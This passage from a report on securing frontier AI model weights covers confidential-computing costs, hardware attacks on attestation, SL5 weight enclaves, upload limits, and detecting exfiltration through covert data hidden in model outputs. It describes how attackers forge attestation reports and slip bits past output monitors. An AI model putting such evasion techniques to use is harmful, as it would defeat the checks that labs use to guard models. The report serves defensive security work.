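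ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. For such cases it recommends dedicated hardware in a controlled building, with confidential computing as an additional layer. This is less discouraging for an AI lab than for an ordinary cloud customer, because a lab guarding a frontier model can run its own machines and measure their whole start-up sequence. ANSSI found that this measurement was impossible with the confidential virtual machines that cloud providers offered in October 2025.

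When isolation is added as an extra layer, a remote attacker has to find two flaws instead of one. The earlier illustrative figure for the chance of a usable flaw somewhere in Kubernetes was 40 percent. If the attacker also has a 20 percent chance of breaking the isolation, and the two are independent, the chance of getting the weights this way falls to 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent. A state that has stockpiled flaws in processor firmware would have a higher chance.

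### What isolation costs in training speed

The published measurements differ enormously, mostly because of how the accelerators encrypt the data they exchange.

| Source | Accelerators | Training job | Time per step, compared with no isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2, software encryption | GPT-2-XL, sharded weights | 1.21 times |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, software encryption | GPT-2-XL, full copies, default settings | 41.6 times |
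| Lee and colleagues | 4, software encryption | The same, with larger transfers | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 1.11 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 1.24 times |

Lee and colleagues had no driver that supported confidential training on several accelerators, so they wrote the encryption themselves as ordinary GPU programs. In data-parallel training, the accelerators pass pieces of the gradients around a ring. With n accelerators and k exchanges per step, the number of cryptographic operations for each accelerator is:

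4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per step, which came to 1,704 operations on four accelerators. Larger transfers cut the exchanges to nine and removed most of the slowdown.

Blackwell accelerators encrypt this traffic much more efficiently. Asad and Grunseid found that isolation reduced the combined speed of a gradient exchange on four B200s from 185 to 156 GB per second, a drop of 16 percent, though their table says 10. Calculations ran at full speed, so the 11 to 13 percent slowdown in ordinary training comes entirely from communication. The 8-bit result is less informative because 8-bit training was already slightly slower than 16-bit on that server without isolation. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential computing systems, but they ran each test on the same machine, changing only whether isolation was on.

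On a single accelerator there is no such traffic. Asad and Grunseid tested only text generation in this case and found slowdowns of under 1 percent to 39 percent, depending on the software. Each command to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. These delays add up in text generation, where each step takes a few milliseconds. A training step takes seconds, so even 10,000 commands would add only 0.12 seconds. The processor also has to encrypt the training data. In Lee and colleagues' two-accelerator tests with large batches of images, this took 6 to 9 percent of the time, but text is much smaller.

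Hardware isolation should cause few problems for checkpoints. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encrypted transfers between the accelerator and the virtual machine ran at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, several times slower than normal. Each accelerator in the 12,000-host run from the inventory has to save 2.2 GB, which would take at most about 0.6 seconds at these speeds. Confidential virtual machines on this system can't use pinned memory, so the checkpoint library needs a different kind of buffer.

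In confidential mode, engineers also lose detailed timing and profiling on the accelerator, which NVIDIA disables because the measurements could reveal secrets. In a run with thousands of accelerators, this makes it harder to find the one that is slowing down the others.

### From one server to a whole rack

The 11 to 13 percent figure applies to a single server. Confidential mode stops the network card from reading accelerator memory directly, so data for another host has to go through the bounce buffer on both machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this effect, but their other figures allow a rough estimate.

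In the 12,000-host run, each host handles a pipeline stage with 125 GB of 16-bit weights. It has to fetch nearly all of them from other hosts for the forward pass, again for the backward pass, and then exchange about as much data in gradients, for a total of 375 GB per step. Suppose each accelerator has a 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 GB per second:

normal: 375 GB / (8 × 50 GB per second) = 0.9 seconds

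confidential: 375 GB / (8 × 10 GB per second) = 4.7 seconds

With steps of 20 seconds, the run would be up to 19 percent slower, on top of the slowdown inside each server. Computation can hide some of this delay, but a run that fetches its weights several times per pass would be delayed more. *The Serialized Bridge* also traces the bottleneck to the confidential data path rather than the accelerator. Two very different Blackwell machines gave the same result when the same software limited both.

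A hardware standard called TDISP should eventually let accelerators and network cards access a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, without the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid's system didn't support it yet.

Protecting larger groups of accelerators together would also help, and support for this has grown quickly. NVIDIA first released confidential computing for its accelerators in 2023. A later mode, described by NVIDIA, put eight Hopper accelerators and their four switches into one confidential virtual machine. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) still listed the Blackwell B200 for single-accelerator use only. Less than a year later, Asad and Grunseid were training on eight of them.

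Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 processors. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, encrypting every connection between the chips. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, it is in production, and CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle are among the first adopters.

A run with 96,000 accelerators would fill 1,333 such racks, so a lot of its traffic would still leave the protected group. But the lab could keep the repeated fetching of weights inside the group by putting each pipeline stage in a single rack. Each accelerator would then send and receive about 3.5 GB of gradients between racks in each step, which would take about a third of a second even at Blackwell's 10 GB per second. The drawback is that the run would have about 83 small replicas instead of 15, each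 with its own full training state.

### When someone can reach the hardware

Chip makers exclude most physical attacks from the threats they say confidential computing can stop. In 2025 several research groups showed that this exclusion matters by demonstrating such attacks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this device cost less than $1,000 to build with second-hand parts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that two other attacks from the same autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on an older type of memory.

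The recorded traffic is encrypted, but current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. The researchers used the resulting patterns to work out secret keys on a fully updated machine, including the key an Intel processor uses for attestation. With that key they could sign reports for software that had no protection. They could also present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and so ran accelerator jobs outside confidential mode while passing the checks. NVIDIA's isolation therefore depends on the processor's, and an attacker can deceive the key service even when the accelerator is working correctly.

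Intel has said that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel, so the attack isn't easy to carry out unnoticed in someone else's datacenter. A state that has already broken into the host and can recruit a technician could still do it.

The attacker may not need one of the lab's own servers. If the key service accepts any genuine processor, a state could buy a processor of the same type, extract the key in its own laboratory and use forged reports to request checkpoint keys. It would still need a connection to the key service and a copy of the encrypted checkpoint. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure locations. A lab with its own cluster can easily do this by recording each processor's identity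 on arrival. It should also permanently remove a processor from the list when the server leaves the building for repair, because a key extracted while the server was away would still work after it returned.

The list doesn't protect a lab if someone tampered with a processor before it arrived. ANSSI notes that vendors also exclude attacks through the manufacturer or its supply chain, including those by states. A state running a top-priority operation might well attack this way, and a lab can do little about it beyond controlling how it buys and transports its machines.

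Even so, isolation helps by shifting the attacker's task from controlling software remotely to reaching the servers physically. Hundreds of people and programs may have remote control of a cluster's software, while only a small group needs to touch the servers, and guards and cameras can watch that group. Asad and colleagues trust whoever houses the machines but not whoever operates the software. In a public cloud, one company usually does both, so the distinction matters little. A lab with its own datacenter can give the two jobs to different people.

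### A design that doesn't trust the processor

*Ascend-CC* shows that the accelerator's security doesn't have to depend on the processor. Its designers treat the whole host, including the processor, as hostile and rely on the accelerator to protect the model and the data. They built the system on a Huawei Ascend 910A and tested it with generative AI models. The model is readable only after it reaches the accelerator, so a device on the host's memory connection would record encrypted weights, and a stolen processor key couldn't decrypt them.

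An attacker who controls the host processor can still send commands to the accelerator, so the accelerator has to limit what each operation may do with protected data. For training, it would also have to encrypt checkpoints, exchange gradients securely with thousands of other accelerators and prove its identity to the key service.

A lab can't add such a design to NVIDIA's current accelerators, whose confidential mode requires a processor with its own protection. The lab would need support from the chip maker and would still have to trust the chip maker's hardware and firmware.

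## What would a narrower training cluster look like, and what would it cost?

A narrower training cluster would put every machine that handles the weights on a small, closed network and keep most other software off it. The most detailed public plan for this is version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, spring 2026). It is designed to counter an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

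### Weight enclaves

The plan places separate networks, called weight enclaves, inside a larger network. The larger network has no connection to the internet or any other outside system, but it can link several sites over encrypted lines. Researchers do most of their work in the larger network. The enclaves are for machines that need direct access to the weights to train and fine-tune the model, generate text with it, or analyse its internal workings.

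An enclave runs only programs that someone has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run code interactively. The accelerators also check signatures, down to the individual operations that make up a job. An attacker could still combine harmless signed operations into a harmful sequence, so Thiergart and colleagues want labs to control the sequence as well.

Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can leave. Anything too large to send at that speed has to be carried out on encrypted drives, with guards or similar protection.

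A general scheduler fits badly into a narrower training cluster because it is designed to start whatever program a user submits. Experiments that AI models write and run go in confined environments on the outer network, where code doesn't need a full human review.

### How long the weights take to leave

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that, because weights are so large, a limit on uploads might prevent theft even if the attacker had complete control of the servers. Such a limit is also relatively simple to enforce.

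The table shows how long a thief using the link's full bandwidth would take to copy out a trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of 16-bit weights, the four-bit version, and a hypothetical version compressed to a sixteenth of the original size.

| Outbound limit | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | 0.125 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
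| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 116 days |

Compression matters because a slow theft gives the defender more time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a simple formula for this. If the defender has a chance p of detecting the theft on any given day, and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability:

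(1 − p)ᵀ

If transfers are limited to 1 megabit per second and the chance of detection is 5 percent per day, a thief copying the full 2 TB succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of success rises to 9 percent with the four-bit version and 55 percent with the smallest version. A lab that based its limit on the size of its own files would badly overestimate its protection.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for the limit, which they list as an open question. For pretraining, it can be very low. Suppose each of the 96,000 accelerators in the inventory run reports 100 bytes of measurements per 20-second step. Sending all of that out would take 3.8 megabits per second. If a program inside the enclave condenses it into a 10-kilobyte summary each step, 4 kilobits per second are enough. A limit of 100 kilobits per second would be 25 times what the summary needs. Over a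 60-day run, a thief using the entire link could take 65 GB, about half the size of the smallest version in the table.

The finished model is still valuable after the run, so the limit has to stay in place as long as the enclave holds a copy.

### The run, component by component

RAND advises labs to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls. It counts one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral, and both companies had shared copies with outsiders. An enclave enforces RAND's advice physically, because the weights would take months to send out and so can't easily end up on somebody's laptop.

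Of the four places that held weights in the inventory, the enclave would take in three: the training hosts, the checkpoint storage, and the machines for rollouts and evaluation. The fourth, the archive, could shrink to a few encrypted drives. Applied to the software of an ordinary run, the same approach gives this list:

| Component | Decision | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training program, communication library, accelerator driver | Keep | Only signed versions run |
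| Linux on the hosts | Replace with a smaller build | It has only the features this hardware needs |
| Slurm or Kubernetes | Replace with a fixed launcher | It can start one signed program |
| Shared file system | Replace with a write-only checkpoint service | Hosts can't read old checkpoints |
| Checkpoint loader | Replace with one that accepts only data | A stored file can't run code |
| Monitoring agents | Replace with one program that sends summaries | Engineers see less detail |
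| Evaluation machines and rollout workers | Keep inside the enclave | Only scores and text leave |
| Code development and data preparation | Move outside | Signed programs and screened data come in |
| Environments for reinforcement learning | Move outside | Untrusted code stays away from the weights |
| Login nodes and command lines | Drop | Nobody can look around in a running job |
| Exported model files and test copies | Drop | Evaluation gets the weights from the training hosts |

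**The launcher.** A single run has no competing users, so it needs only a way to start the training program, replace failed hosts and stop. A launcher for this could work in four steps:

1. Two people sign a manifest with the hash of the training program, its settings, and the list of hosts and spares.
2. Each host starts from a read-only system, checks the signatures and waits.
3. A supervisor gives each host its position in the run, and the host starts the program in the manifest.
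4. When a host fails and the healthy replicas confirm it, the supervisor gives its position to a spare.

The supervisor's commands contain a position but no program name. Someone who takes over the supervisor can stop the run or mix up the positions, but can't start a program that copies the weights unless the code that receives the commands also has a flaw. PyTorch's launcher, torchrun, already assigns positions and restarts failed processes, though another program has to start torchrun on each host. The whole launcher might need a few thousand lines of code, compared with hundreds of thousands in Slurm.

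The checkpoint service would accept an encrypted chunk under a new name, confirm that it has stored the chunk, and refuse every other request from a training host. Restores would use a separate connection that two people have to switch on.

The storage has to be inside the enclave, since a 14 TB checkpoint would take 130 days to leave at 10 megabits per second. This also limits the damage if a checkpoint key leaks, because the encrypted files are subject to the same bandwidth limit as the weights. To protect against losing the checkpoints in a fire, the lab would still want to send a drive to another site from time to time, encrypted a second time with a key that has never been on a training host.

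**Evaluation.** Evaluation requires sending test questions into the cluster and scores out. The link can also carry the answers out for people to read. Ten million tokens of text take up about 40 MB, which a 100-kilobit-per-second link can send in 53 minutes.

Research on the model's internal workings suffers much more. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 numbers per token, one token's internal state is 3.2 MB at 16 bits per number and takes over four minutes to send. Researchers would therefore have to analyze it inside the enclave, using pre-signed programs. This is a real loss, because much of this research is exploratory and some of it serves safety.

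Reinforcement learning needs a looser bandwidth limit. If 10,000 attempts run at once, each producing 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token, they generate 16 megabits per second. Most of the text is often the model's reasoning, which the environments don't need, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before the output leaves. If nine-tenths of the text stays inside, the link still needs 1.6 megabits per second, and at that speed the smallest version in the table could leave in a week. The rollout workers have to be in the same enclave as the trainer, because even a sparse 20 GB update would take more than a day to send over that link.

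A lab can also check whether outgoing text comes from the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a separate server that verifies a random sample of outputs. The attacker must not be able to predict which outputs will be checked, or they could hide stolen data in the rest. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a statistical test that a lab can repeat after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed level.

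In tests on four models, it quickly caught attackers who ignored the random seed that determines the choice of words. Some who accounted for the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, the reinforcement learning job above would leak 1,500 bits per second. At that rate, a thief would need 21 years to get the smallest version of the model, but less than a second to get an encryption key.

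### Software with a mathematical proof

Small components are also easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. Nevo wants DARPA, the US defence research agency, to set up a formal verification programme for frontier AI systems. Researchers have already verified software of roughly the kinds an enclave needs, but they have proved different properties of each.

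Researchers at MIT proved in 2015 that their file system FSCQ recovers correctly from a crash at any moment. A 2018 extension, SFSCQ, came with a proof of confidentiality, meaning that one user's file contents can't influence what another user sees. Both file systems run on a single machine, so neither could replace Lustre, but they are closer to what one server in the checkpoint service needs. Since the chunks arrive encrypted, the crash proof would be more useful there than the confidentiality proof.

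In 2024, the Anvil project verified three Kubernetes controllers, which manage ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and Fluent Bit. The proofs show that each controller eventually brings the system to the state specified in its description and keeps it there, despite crashes and delays. This makes the controllers more reliable but does little against theft, because a verified controller will also carry out a description that an attacker has changed. An enclave launcher instead needs a proof that it never starts a program missing from the signed manifest.

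The best-known verified operating-system kernel is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers proved in 2009 that the code meets its specification, and later that it isolates programs from each other. It could run the supervisor or the key server, but it can't simply replace Linux on the training hosts, because the accelerator drivers are written for Linux.

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs, so effort is a smaller obstacle than it was. Choosing the right specification is still hard, and a proof covers only what the specification mentions, so a processor flaw or a timing leak can remain.

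### Slower work and fewer people

The ban on interactive work would probably cause the most daily trouble. When a run goes wrong, engineers normally log in to a host, try commands and change the code. In an enclave, they would have to reproduce the problem outside, write a fix, test it and get it signed. But many problems appear only at full scale or on one faulty chip. Some of Meta's investigations into silent data corruption took several days even with ordinary access.

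Suppose a 60-day run needs ten urgent fixes, and the extra testing and signing stops it for four hours each time. The run loses 40 hours, or 2.8 percent of its time. At $2 per accelerator per hour, that would cost $7.7 million on a cluster of 96,000 accelerators. A lab could reduce this loss by signing diagnostic programs in advance, such as those that test a chip or compare two replicas. It could also let the run continue from a healthy state while engineers work on the fix. The loss would be tolerable for a finished design that the lab runs for two months, but much worse for a team that changes its training code every day.

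Operators need physical access too. Under the standard, two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in the protected area at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. If 20 of the roughly 80 failures a day require an hour's work on a server, making technicians work in pairs would add 20 hours of labour a day. That labour would cost little compared with the accelerators, but finding and vetting the technicians is likely to be harder than paying them.

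Brundage warns in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company that sharply tightens security on its own slows its research and products. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute. Shared research could make tighter security less of a burden for everyone, which is one argument for developing launchers and checkpoint services jointly.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't separate the cost of the security measures from that of a large datacentre. Money alone wouldn't be enough today. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect their memory without relying on the host's processor, which NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can't do, and they warn that new hardware security features take years to develop.

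### Runs in several buildings

Meta's test with 98,000 GPUs used four buildings. If each replica sends 2 TB of 16-bit gradients per 20-second step, a link between two sites has to carry at least 800 gigabits per second. That is 80,000 times a limit of 10 megabits per second, and a thief could use such a link to copy the model in 20 seconds.

Neighbouring buildings on a campus might count as one facility, because the standard has rules for encrypted cables between buildings, which must run in hardened, alarmed conduits. A lab could also use one very large building, as xAI did in Memphis in 2024 for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The single-facility rule therefore doesn't prevent runs of Meta's size. It would be much harder to follow for a run with several times as many accelerators, which may need more power than one site can get.

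Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether long-distance links between training sites can withstand a state attacker, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in a row. If the links can't, large transfers would have to travel on drives, which might rule out training across distant sites. The researchers mention a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day by courier.

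At 20 seconds per step, a cluster completes 4,320 steps a day. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of accelerators train separately for about 500 steps before they combine their results. Exchanging results once a day would make that interval almost nine times as long, and the separate copies could drift too far apart to combine well. A 2 TB update would fit on one drive, so the delay is a bigger problem than the amount of data.

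### What laboratories say they do

Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5, and labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it unless they change course.

Public commitments have been well below that level. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for comparable models. Both companies may have gone further since those 2025 commitments.

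Anthropic has published the most about measures like those in the standard. In May 2025 it introduced ASL-3, a set of more than 100 security controls. Anthropic says these include two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of programs allowed to run on staff computers, and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. These controls resemble parts of an enclave, but they are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

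Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolating whole networks was feasible within one to two years. It has still built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much that security would reduce productivity. Anthropic reports that it plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon, and that it gave physical security less attention in this work. It has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

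In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes that the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

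Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay sets a lab back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, and a reader asked in the comments whether Anthropic was simply between training runs anyway. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a lab that had to stop training for the six months the SL5 Task Force allows for the switch could lose its entire lead. To avoid that, it would need to have the building, the launcher and the checkpoint service ready before it decided to use them.
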